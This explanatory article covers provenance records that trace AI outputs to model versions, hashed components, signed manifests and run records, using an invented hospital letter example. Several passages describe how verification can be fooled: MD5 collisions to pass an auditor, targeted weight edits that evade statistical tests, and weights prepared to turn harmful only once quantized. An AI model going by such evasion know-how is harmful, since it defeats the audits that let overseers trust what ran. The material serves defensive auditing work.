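# Provenance records for AI outputs: tracing an output to its model version and hashed components

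## What is a provenance record for an AI output?

A provenance record for an AI output is a stored entry that lists the model version, the prompts, and any adapters (small add-on files of weights), skills (packaged instructions for a task) and tools (programs the model can call) used to produce a particular piece of text. It also includes an integrity hash for each item, a short value computed from the file or text, so that a reader can later check whether the version they have matches the one used. People usually see the need for such a record only after an output has gone wrong.

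Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a healthy London man in his mid-20s who was invited to a diabetic eye screening though he had never had diabetes. His medical file held a summary marked as the work of "Annie AI", a tool from the company Anima Health. The summary wrongly listed Type 2 diabetes and likely angina, when he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A spokesman blamed human error, saying that a member of staff had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

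That account explains how the summary got into the file, but not where its contents came from. The address looks like placeholder text. It could have come from an example in a prompt, a test document entered by mistake, or the model's weights, and each would need a different fix. The summary alone doesn't show which source is the right one. The setting is no longer unusual. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that the health service in England uses 27 different AI scribes, programs that listen to consultations and draft the notes and letters. One of them dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", and a patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found.

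### From a request to a text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input. The program splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, in front of them. It uses the weights and these tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The program repeats this process several hundred times to write a one-page letter.

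The usual rule for turning scores into probabilities is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose a letter so far reads "take one tablet" and only three tokens are in play: "once" with a score of 3, "twice" with 2 and "nightly" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. At T = 0.5 they are 87.9, 11.9 and 0.2 percent, so a lower temperature favors the leading token.

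The software picks each token using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking what a provider ran, works with one way of picking tokens called Gumbel-Max sampling, in which the software uses the seed to draw a noise value for each token, adds it to the token's score, and takes the token with the highest total. In the example above, at T = 1, suppose one seed gives noise of 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. The totals are 3.1, 3.4 and −0.3, and the instruction in the letter is to take the tablet twice a day. Another seed gives noise of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.1, so the totals are 3.8, 2.2 and 1.1, and the letter reads "once". The weights and the prompt are the same in both cases. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, but a hosted model can still answer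 the same request differently because of numerical variation between runs, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

So one configuration can produce many texts. Many configurations can also produce the same text, which is the bigger problem for provenance. The formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens, any model with a suitable vocabulary could in principle have written any letter. A text can make one source more probable than another, but it can't establish which one produced it.

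Knowing the weights would not be enough to explain an output either. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction accidentally included in the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as dating the change to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. If xAI's account is right, a record that listed only the weights would have been the same before and after that update.

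A model's public name is even weaker evidence. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, made 248,400 calls to models from five providers, asking each to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. One model was still available under the same identifier a year after the first round, but its bias toward founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. A user could not have seen the change in any single response, so Facchini wants every response to include the version of the model that generated it.

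A watermark, by contrast, is a signal in the wording itself, so it survives when someone copies the text elsewhere. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) tests a signal of this general type, but rates a separate authenticated record as simpler and stronger wherever someone can store one. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to publish "data provenance", which documents the material used to train a model but doesn't identify which model wrote a given output.

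### Hashes, signatures, commitments and trees

A hash function takes a string of bytes of practically any length and returns a value of fixed length. The most widely used one for this purpose is SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). The 2015 edition did not change the method. SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a single word or a weight file of several hundred gigabytes. The word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello", which differs by one bit in memory, gives one that begins 185f8db3.

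There are more possible files than there are 256-bit values, so some different files must have the same hash. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find such a pair in practice. A brute-force search for a SHA-256 collision would take around 2^128 computations, which is too many to carry out. An ordinary PC can find a collision in seconds for MD5, an older function still used in some software. This matters because the party that prepares a file is often the one being audited. With MD5, a dishonest provider could construct two adapters with the same hash, give the auditor the harmless one and run the other.

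A matching hash shows that a file contains the same bytes that somebody hashed, but not who hashed them, when they did it, or whether the file ever ran.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a statement. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer typically hashes the message and computes the signature from that hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. If a provider signs a list of five files and someone later replaces one entry, the check fails. The provider also cannot easily disown the list. Both protections depend on the private key staying secret, since anyone who steals it can sign as the provider. A valid signature doesn't show that the list is accurate, because a provider can sign a false list.

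A commitment is a published value that fixes data without revealing it. A hash of a large, secret file can serve as one. In the auditing scheme of *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its reference model at deployment, which commits it to those weights while keeping them confidential. If a dispute arises later, the provider can show the weights to an expert under seal, and the expert can hash them and compare the result with the published hash. A hash alone may not hide a short text. If a clinic publishes the hash of a field that can only read "diabetic" or "not diabetic", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. To prevent this, the clinic can attach a long random value to the text before hashing and keep that value secret until disclosure.

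A Merkle tree is a way to commit to many items at once. Take four files A, B, C and D, write H for the hash function and + for joining two values end to end. The provider hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair of pairs:

root = H( H(H(A) + H(B)) + H(H(C) + H(D)) ).

The root alone identifies the exact contents of all four files. To show that B is among them, the provider supplies B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The reader uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one, without seeing the other three files. The saving grows with the number of files, and for 100,000 the reader needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for AI inference that others can re-run and check, uses a Merkle root to identify the exact outside documents and tool results that a prompt refers to.

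### The provenance chain in a hospital

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft letters to patients. An outside company, the provider, runs the assistant, which produces 100,000 letters a month. The assistant has one set of base weights, one adapter that the provider trained on discharge letters, one system prompt, and two tools, one that fetches the patient's record and one that looks up medicines. The hospital's auditor is the verifier, the party that checks the provider's claims about what ran.

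The provider keeps a manifest, a signed list of the components in force. In simplified form, with invented and shortened hashes, it looks like this:

| Component | Version | Integrity hash |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 4.2 | 9c41…07e8 |
| Adapter: discharge letters | 7 | 51fa…b3d0 |
| Tool: patient-record lookup | 3 | e806…2c19 |
| Tool: medicines lookup | 5 | 0b7d…94aa |
| System prompt | 12 | 73c2…f615 |

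The manifest as a whole has a hash of its own, d27b…4e90. For every letter the provider's software also writes a run record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 |
| Time | October 14, 10:42 |
| Hash of the request | 6ae9…d102 |
| Hash of the response | c35f…8b77 |
| Hash of the manifest in force | d27b…4e90 |
| Temperature and seed | 0.7; 771204 |
| Signature | the provider's |

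Records in working systems have a similar structure. The signed receipt in *EigenAI* holds a hash of the request, a hash of the output and a model identifier, and the request fixes the seed, the rule for picking tokens, the type of graphics chip and its driver version. The hospital's manifest is cruder and leaves out the number format, the filters, the routing and the serving software, any of which can also change a letter.

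A patient complains that a letter of October 14 wrongly mentions diabetes. The auditor hashes the text of the letter, searches the run records for that value and finds it in record 48,213. This works only if the hospital kept the response exactly as it arrived, because even one extra line break would change the hash and the search would find nothing. The auditor then hashes the manifest and compares the result with the value in the run record. Finally, the auditor hashes each of the five files and compares the result with that file's line in the manifest. These three checks confirm the links from output to run record, from run record to manifest and from manifest to files, which together make up the provenance chain.

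A failed comparison also helps the auditor locate the problem. If the adapter's hash doesn't match, the archived file is not the version 7 named in the manifest, but the auditor can't tell from the hash whether someone swapped the file or a disk corrupted it. If the provider has deleted the adapter, the auditor still has the hash but no file to compare it with. Researchers who depend on hosted models face this problem too. *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of how well models write programs in the logic language Datalog, stored the model identifier returned with each direct call. Researchers can use such a record to detect a later change of model, but not to recover the old model.

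### Three claims: integrity, origin and completeness

Integrity is the claim that the letter, the records and the files have not changed since someone hashed them. The comparisons above support this claim directly and require little trust in the provider's honesty, as long as the auditor got at least one of the hashes from a place the provider could not rewrite. A provider that controls every copy can alter a file, recompute all the hashes that depend on it and sign again. Logs in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, with copies held outside the provider's control, are meant to make such changes detectable.

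Origin is the claim that the listed configuration generated the letter, which the comparisons cannot establish. Suppose the provider's servers were overloaded on the morning of October 14 and passed some requests, including the one for this letter, to a smaller model, while the logging software kept writing d27b…4e90 into every run record. Every hash would match and every signature would verify, even though a different model wrote the letter. The protocol in *AEX* (Guan, 2026) has the same limit. It adds a signed statement to each response that binds it to the request, which shows that a trusted issuer signed the pairing. Guan states that this does not prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt was present.

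Such substitution happens. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83 percent of the endpoints it evaluated failed a check of the model's identity. Because these endpoints were unofficial, the figure can't be used to estimate how often large providers substitute models. Still, the audit shows that a model's name on a response is weak evidence for the origin claim. Better evidence has to come from re-running the model, trusted hardware, cryptographic proof or tests on the outputs.

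Completeness is the claim that every letter has a run record and that nobody has removed any records. An auditor can't use record 48,213, however sound, to check letters that have no record, and those may well be the ones that matter, for instance if logging failed whenever the cheaper model took over. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes a software library that keeps evidence trails for AI-assisted decisions, states that the system can expose later edits and deletions in a sealed log but assumes that the software recorded events faithfully in the first place. A letter that never entered the log leaves no gap in it, so the auditor needs a count from another source. If the hospital's mail system sent out 100,000 of the assistant's letters in October and the provider can produce only 99,640 run records, then 360 patients have a letter that nobody can trace.

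## What identifies a model version: its name, its file hash or its whole configuration?

The hospital's manifest identifies its base weights by the version number 4.2 and the hash 9c41…07e8. The provider chose the version number and could later attach it to other weights. The hash is computed from the bytes of the file, so the provider doesn't choose it. An auditor would prefer the hash, but most customers never see one. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, and a customer who calls such a model over an API (an interface through which one program uses another) receives the output text and a model name.

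### What a name fixes

A model name can be a snapshot, which always refers to the same weights, or an alias, which the provider occasionally moves to newer weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the introduction of one alias, chat-latest, on May 5, 2026, and updates to it on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. The rule for which model it points to also changed, from the "Instant" model then running in ChatGPT in June to the latest model open to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. If the hospital's assistant had used chat-latest, its letters of October 6 and October 8 would have come from different models under the same name.

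Names that look more permanent can also be reassigned to a different model version. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI switched gpt-realtime-mini, sora-2 and several other audio and video model names to snapshots from December. Customers who wanted the earlier snapshots had to request them by their dated names, such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

The form of a model name doesn't show whether it always refers to the same version. Up to its 4.5 models, Anthropic put the date in the snapshot's name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and used the short form claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias that could move to a newer snapshot. In its 2025 *Models overview*, Anthropic told customers that aliases typically moved within a week of a new release. Since the 4.6 generation, the short name is itself the snapshot's name, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is fixed even though it looks like the older alias. In *Model IDs and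 versioning*, Anthropic calls it a common misconception that this name points to the newest version, and promises to release updated weights under a new name.

OpenAI has also stopped putting dates in the names of its newest text models. It lists dated names up to gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let a customer lock in a specific version, but the only name it gives for that purpose is gpt-6-astra. If OpenAI changed the weights behind that name, customers would have no dated version to go back to. Google's Gemini documentation made a similar distinction in 2025 between stable names and "latest" names that moved with new releases.

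One release can also have several names. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6 is called anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1 on Amazon's Bedrock service, where some newer models also get a regional prefix. An auditor who looked for exact name matches would count this one model as two.

Software can look up the snapshot behind an alias. Anthropic's *Ein Modell abrufen* documents a call that takes an alias and returns the full model identifier. The result holds only for the moment of the call, so the software has to make the call when it generates the letter and store the result in the run record. An auditor who makes the call in December gets the identifier current in December, which may not be the one in use on October 14.

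Even a fixed name identifies only part of the system. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can all change while the identifier and the weights stay the same. It says such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI's changelog shows, for example, that the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in how both models encoded images. It kept the names and advised customers to rerun their evaluations on image tasks. If the hospital's assistant had used GPT-6 Sol to read scanned referral notes, its letters of September 24 and September 26 would show the same model name, even though the software had read the scans differently.

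Other names cover more than a model. In November 2026 OpenAI released gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare, which pairs an existing model with a harness (the software around the model) built for clinical questions. Under this name, the model's web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. A customer who noticed a change in the answers would not know whether the model, the harness or the index had caused it.

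Some APIs also return a code for the system that runs the named model. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced the system_fingerprint, a short string returned with a response so that customers could notice changes to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, in a version from May 2026, still listed the field but marked it as optional, and Microsoft documents the same field for OpenAI models on its own cloud. The string represents the "backend configuration", which makes it the closest thing to a configuration identifier in these APIs. However, it is not an integrity hash, because customers have no files from which to recompute it. A new value shows that something changed but does not identify the change.

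The fingerprint can also vary when nothing has changed. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported that four calls to gpt-3.5-turbo returned one fingerprint three times and another once. That would happen if OpenAI spread requests across two backends. The fingerprint still belongs in a run record, because an auditor can use it to sort letters by backend and see whether the errors cluster in one group.

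### How a publisher signs a model's files

A file hash is available for models that anyone can download, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard way to publish it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all of a model's files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) illustrates the process with Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model.

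The signing program first computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the file that defines how text splits into tokens). It then writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash, in the form of an in-toto statement, an existing format for claims about software. The program must put the list in a canonical form, a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same bytes to sign. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the program can also compute a root hash, a single value that other documents can use to refer to the whole model. If the hospital's base weights came as thirty files, 9c41…07e8 would be their root hash.

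Next, the publisher signs the manifest. The program puts the manifest and signature into an envelope, then puts the envelope into a Sigstore bundle with whatever a reader needs to check the signature, such as the public key or a chain of certificates. It saves the bundle as a separate file, model.sig, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

A publisher can sign with its own key, but must then keep that key secret for as long as readers trust it. The open-source signing service Sigstore avoids long-lived keys, as its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The training software proves its identity through an existing login, such as a company's Google or GitHub account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions. The signature bundle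 includes proof of the log entry, so readers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

A rogue employee with access to the company's login could still sign a bad model, but doing so would leave a record in a public log. The company will notice the record only if somebody watches the log, and Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for entries under their own identity.

After downloading the model, the reader's software verifies the signature, confirms that the reader trusts the signer, recomputes the hash of every file and compares each one with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, the check succeeded on the original folder but failed after Red Hat deleted config.json, a small settings file, even though the weights were intact. Failing in this case is useful because the settings affect how the software uses the weights. A single signature over the whole list also lets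 the software detect when someone has combined a genuine tokenizer from one release with genuine weights from another, which it would miss if each file were signed separately.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring the format to Google's model hub Kaggle. Sigstore signs model files at rest and does not cover the outputs, as Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft that proposes signing a model's whole life cycle.

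### What it costs to hash a large model

A hash function has to read every byte, so hashing time grows with the size of the model and depends on the machine. In an older benchmark that Sigstore ran once, signing a 14 GB model took 12.2 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors. When the program split the files into 1 GB pieces and hashed them in parallel, signing took 2.1 seconds. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes.

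Hashing a file in fourteen pieces gives different values from hashing it whole, so the publisher and the reader must use the same piece size for their values to match. Model hubs often offer the same weights in several file formats. Because the manifest lists every file separately, a reader can also save time by hashing only the format that will run.

With very large models the disk matters more than the processor. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this on a rented server with 32 GB of memory and a disk that could move 125 MiB per second. The test files had the sizes of models with roughly 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, though they consisted almost entirely of random filler, which takes as long to copy and hash as real weights. Kliukovkin compared a plain download with two ways of computing a SHA-256 hash:

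| Median time in seconds | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a hash | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash computed during the download | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hash computed after the download | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash the data faster than the disk and the network could deliver it. Hashing afterwards added 53 percent, or about 20 minutes, at 140 GB. That file was more than four times the size of the server's memory, so the program had to read it from the disk again. At 14 GB the file fitted in memory, and hashing afterwards added 7 percent. Kliukovkin did not measure the time needed to verify a signature, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

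Cost is therefore a weak reason for skipping the check. The harder problem is to put it in the right place.

### Between the download and the server's memory

Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, the software that starts and stops programs across a cluster of machines. When demand rises, KServe starts another copy of the model server, and a helper program downloads the weights, usually from a storage bucket or a model hub. The cluster applies its rules about what may run before this download begins, when it can inspect only the address of the weights. Anyone who can change the bucket's contents, or point the hub's revision to other files, can therefore deploy different weights without breaking those rules.

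One remedy is to package the weights as a container image, the format clusters already use for programs, and to request the image by its hash. The cluster can then check the reference before anything starts, and the machine fetches the content with that hash. Later starts are also faster because the machine keeps a copy. A new server for the 140 GB model gave its first answer after 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when the helper had to download the weights again. However, the first fetch took about twice as long as a plain download.

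For models that stay in buckets, Kliukovkin has proposed that the helper program compare the download with an expected hash or check its OpenSSF signature. The KServe community was still reviewing the design when the study came out in July 2026. Under this design, the server would not start if the signature were missing, because an attacker who controls the bucket can delete it. The signed statement would also have to give the expected model name and, where available, the version. Otherwise, unless the helper checked for an exact hash, an attacker could put back an older model with known faults, and the publisher's genuine signature on it would pass.

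Kliukovkin acknowledges that even this design leaves a gap. The helper checks the files only once, at the start. Another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards, and if the model server crashes and restarts on its own, it loads the files again without a new check. A successful check therefore shows the hospital's auditor only that the right files were on the disk when the server started. To conclude that those files were used for the letter of October 14, the auditor has to trust the provider's machines and everyone who could write to them in the meantime.

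### Quantized files and the hashes they lose

A provider can also change the file openly and for good reason. Publishers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, but many users run a quantized version, which stores each weight in about 4 bits and so needs much less memory. A common method divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block and a small whole-number code for each weight. With a scale of 0.02, the code 7 represents a weight of 0.14. The quantized file's hashes differ from the original's, and the original publisher's signature does not cover it.

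The quantized file's creator can sign it, but the signature shows who published the file, not whether the conversion is faithful. The obvious test is to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare hashes, as programmers do when they verify software by rebuilding it from source code.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many model repositories a reader could verify. They took the 200 most downloaded repositories of quantized models in the GGUF format on the model hub Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weights. For each of the remaining 198, they inspected one representative file and the model card, where the publisher describes the model. The original weights and the calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories. No repository recorded the environment in which the publisher made the file, meaning the compiler,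 processor type and arithmetic settings. Liu and Tsai's rule required all of this information, so they counted 0 of the 198 repositories as verifiable.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because the GGUF format has no field for the environment and every file was bound to fail that part of the test. Liu and Tsai's attempt to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories is more informative. Using only the model cards, they got one exact match. After they supplied two missing pieces of information, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor, and five did on an ARM processor.

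One missing piece was the recipe. The publisher had stored some parts of the models at higher precision than the standard recipe does, although a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a single setting. This information was in the finished file's header but not on the card. The other missing piece was a compiler setting for sums of the form a × b + c. A processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations in one step and round once. Suppose it keeps two significant digits and has to compute 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.054. With two roundings, 1.69 becomes 1.7, and 1.754 becomes 1.8. With one rounding, 1.744 becomes 1.7. Similar differences in much later digits sometimes lead the quantizing program to choose another scale for a block, which also changes the stored codes.

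In a separate test, two machines with default settings produced different files from identical inputs in three of four formats. With the one-step operation switched off, the machines produced identical files in all four. The model's quality hardly changed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it.

Liu and Tsai never reproduced the eighth file exactly. It was made with an older version of the software, which adapts its calculations to the exact processor. They tried six configurations and matched at most 170 of the file's 339 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model. They also failed to recreate a calibration file from the text its publisher had used. Their values differed from the published ones by a few thousandths of a percent, but this changed 141 of 335 tensors in the quantized model. A publisher therefore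 has to release the calibration file itself and sign its hash.

Liu and Tsai found that it is unsafe for a verifier to accept small differences in a model's weights. To avoid false alarms across the environments they had measured, a verifier of one small model would have to tolerate up to about two million evenly scattered changes among 1.1 billion weights. A targeted attack can use far fewer. By slightly editing the numbers that represent a single word, they got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. An exact comparison of hashes would have detected it. However, an exact rebuild can't reveal that a model's author prepared the original weights to turn harmful only when someone quantizes them, because the conversion is faithful and the rebuilt file matches.

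The study covers files that people download and run with llama.cpp. It does not measure how often hosted services quantize their models, and Liu and Tsai did not test the methods that quantize on graphics chips. The study is still relevant to the hospital's manifest. If 9c41…07e8 is the hash of the 16-bit release and the provider's servers load a 4-bit version, the manifest correctly identifies the release but not the version that generated the letters. The provider should list the hash of the file that the server loads, along with the hash of the original, the recipe, the calibration file and the conversion environment. If the server quantizes the weights only as it loads them, there is no quantized file to hash, and the manifest has to list the original's hash and the quantization settings instead. Without such entries, an auditor would have to look for signs of quantization in the outputs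 with statistical tests on a running model.

### The same weights can behave differently

Even if the provider gets all of this right and the server loads exactly the file in the manifest, the letters can still go wrong in ways that no file hash would reveal.

In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explaining why its Claude models had given worse answers in the preceding weeks. One cause was a fault in sampling, the step that picks the next token. On some servers with Google's TPU chips, the compiled code that finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned a wrong result and could drop the most probable token altogether. In the earlier example of the tablets, dropping "once" would raise the probability of "twice" from 25.9 to 88.1 percent, and most patients would read the wrong dose. The model's weights were not at fault, so a record with only its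 name and file hash would look the same for a healthy server and a faulty one. If the record also included the chip type and compiler version, an investigator could sort the outputs by them.

The question arises more widely with open-weight models because many companies host the same release. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, compared outside vendors of the model with its own service on requests that involved calling tools. Some vendors' results were only 61 to 72 percent similar to Moonshot's. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and don't identify the cause. A vendor may have quantized the weights, used a different template for turning a conversation into tokens, or run faulty software for reading the model's tool calls. Only quantization would change the weights, so a vendor with either of the other faults could show an auditor files whose hashes all matched Moonshot's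 release, while its customers still got different tool calls from Moonshot's own customers.

With routing, even the weights can differ from the ones the customer expects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A customer could therefore ask for one model and get an answer from another without any fault in the system. This is substitution if the provider claims that Fable 5's weights produced every answer, but not if it claims to run a service that includes the router. In both cases, an auditor checking a single answer needs to know which model produced it. A manifest contains the same routing rules for every request, so it can't identify that model, and the provider has to enter it in the run record.

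### Which identifier for which purpose

To cover the cases above, the provider would have to add lines like these to the hospital's manifest, again with invented values:

| Component | Version | Integrity hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as loaded, 4-bit | 4.2-q4 | 2a7e…c583 |
| Quantization recipe and calibration file | 2 | f10b…6d27 |
| Conversation template | 9 | 84d3…1ea0 |
| Routing rules | 31 | b95c…702f |
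| Input and output filters | 17 | 3e68…a94b |
| Serving software, compiler and drivers | 2026.10.2 | c7f1…58d6 |

The hash of the extended manifest then identifies the configuration. It changes whenever the provider installs a new driver, even if every letter would have come out the same. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers and stated that the weights had not changed. A hash over the whole configuration would have changed that day. The auditor therefore needs the manifest itself as well as its hash. If two letters have different manifest hashes, the auditor can compare the manifests line by line and find that only the serving software differs. The auditor would still have to run tests to find out whether that difference affected the letters.

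Providers may not want to publish their filters or routing rules, since people could use them to get around the safeguards. They can publish hashes of these components as commitments instead. An auditor still relies on the provider to list every component that matters, because a component missing from the manifest has no hash to check.

A model's name is the right identifier for requesting the model, describing it in public and finding out when the provider plans to retire it. The hospital should request a snapshot where one exists and store the name returned with each response. The name is poor evidence in a dispute because the hospital has only the provider's word that it identifies the model that ran.

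A file hash is the right identifier for telling whether two copies of a model are the same and for checking a download against what the publisher signed. Checking the download requires trust in the signer's identity, but not in the storage bucket, hub or network that delivered the files. Only someone with access to the files can check their hash, which excludes nearly every customer of a closed model.

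To investigate the patient's complaint about the October 14 letter, the auditor needs the whole configuration, because the error may have come from the weights, the template, a filter or a faulty compiler. The auditor can rule out any of these only if the record covers them all. The run record should therefore hold the hash of the full manifest and the details that vary between requests: the model that answered, the server or backend that ran it, and the sampling settings.

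## How are skills, tools, adapters and prompts recorded as hashed components?

The hospital's manifest has one line each for the adapter, the two tools and the system prompt. These are capability components, separately stored parts that change what the assistant can do or how it does it. Their hashes look alike, but some cover less of the component than others. The provider can hash everything in its own adapter, but for a tool that another company runs, it may have only a public description to hash.

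### What there is to hash in each component

A common type of adapter stores two narrow matrices, A and B, for each large weight matrix W that it adjusts. The software then computes

W′ = W + s × B × A,

where s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, so hashing an adapter takes little time. The scaling factor usually sits in a separate settings file. Someone who doubles s doubles the adapter's effect without changing A or B, so the provider has to hash the settings as well as the matrices. The record also needs the hash of the base weights, because the same A and B give a different model when added to a different W.

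A skill is usually a folder, and *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as packages of metadata, written instructions, code and reference files. The provider should hash every file, since an edited script can matter as much as an edited instruction. Even then, the stored text may differ from what the model reads. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, notes that a skill in Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands and insert their results into its text before the model sees it. Two runs using the same skill file can therefore give the model different instructions.

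System prompts have the same problem if they contain blanks for the date or the ward. The manifest can hold the hash of the template, but the run record needs the hash of the completed text.

A retrieval index lets a model search a collection of documents. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that the software can find passages close in meaning to a question. The provider can hash the documents, the embedding model and the finished index. It should hash the index because some indexing programs use random numbers, so the same documents can produce different indexes and different search results. If the provider keeps 100,000 passages in a Merkle tree, replacing one means recomputing only its own hash and 17 others, so even frequent updates can take little computation.

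A tool has a definition, which the model reads, and code, which runs when the model calls the tool. The definition gives the tool's name, describes what it does and specifies the inputs it accepts. A provider that has the code can hash both parts.

### The skills manifest hash

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, combines an agent's components into a single value, the skills manifest hash:

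H = SHA-256( canonical list of (identifier, version, component hash, permissions) ).

The entry for the hospital's patient-record lookup might be "patient-record lookup, 3, e806…2c19, read only". Giving the tool permission to write to the records would change H even if the code stayed the same. Zhou's component hash covers the source code of open-source tools, but for closed tools it covers only a public descriptor with the name, version and interface.

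An issuer puts H into a signed certificate, which separately names the agent's model. When the agent asks for access to something protected, such as patient records, the verifier recomputes H from the current components and refuses access if it differs from the certified value. Zhou gives the example of an agent certified to write code and run unit tests that later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials would still work under ordinary identity systems, but under Zhou's scheme it loses access until a person or organization approves the new list.

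The check takes about 5 microseconds for ten tools. In a test with five agents that called Claude models, it detected both a tool missing from the manifest and a tool whose code had been replaced. It raised no false alarms in 630 tool calls during clean runs. However, a dishonest provider that controls the software listing the current components could submit the certified list even if it had loaded different ones.

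Zhou also suggests wildcard entries such as "web_search@^2.0", which covers later 2.x releases, so that routine updates don't need a new certificate. But with a wildcard entry, an auditor can't tell from the manifest which release ran.

As with OpenSSF's signed file lists, the list must be in canonical form so that the same components always give the same hash. Otherwise, one server might write {"id":"records","version":3} and another {"version":3,"id":"records"}, and the verifier would report a mismatch even though the content is identical. Zhou's software therefore sorts the entries and encodes them in CBOR, a compact binary format. The encoding must also keep fields separate, because if the software joined them, "lookup1" in version 2 and "lookup" in version 12 would both become "lookup12". CBOR prevents this by storing the length of each piece of text.

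Sorting also discards the order in which a language model reads its tool definitions, and that order can change its output. Two servers that present the same tools in different orders would have the same H, so the run record should also include a hash of the full prompt as the model received it.

### Capabilities and context

Zhou deliberately excludes the conversation from the hash H. An agent's capabilities determine which actions it can take. They change rarely, and a change should need approval. Context, such as the user's messages and the agent's memories, determines which of those actions the agent chooses. It changes with every interaction, so if H covered it, each new message would cancel the agent's certificate. Zhou records context in a separate ledger, which stores hashes of each input and output.

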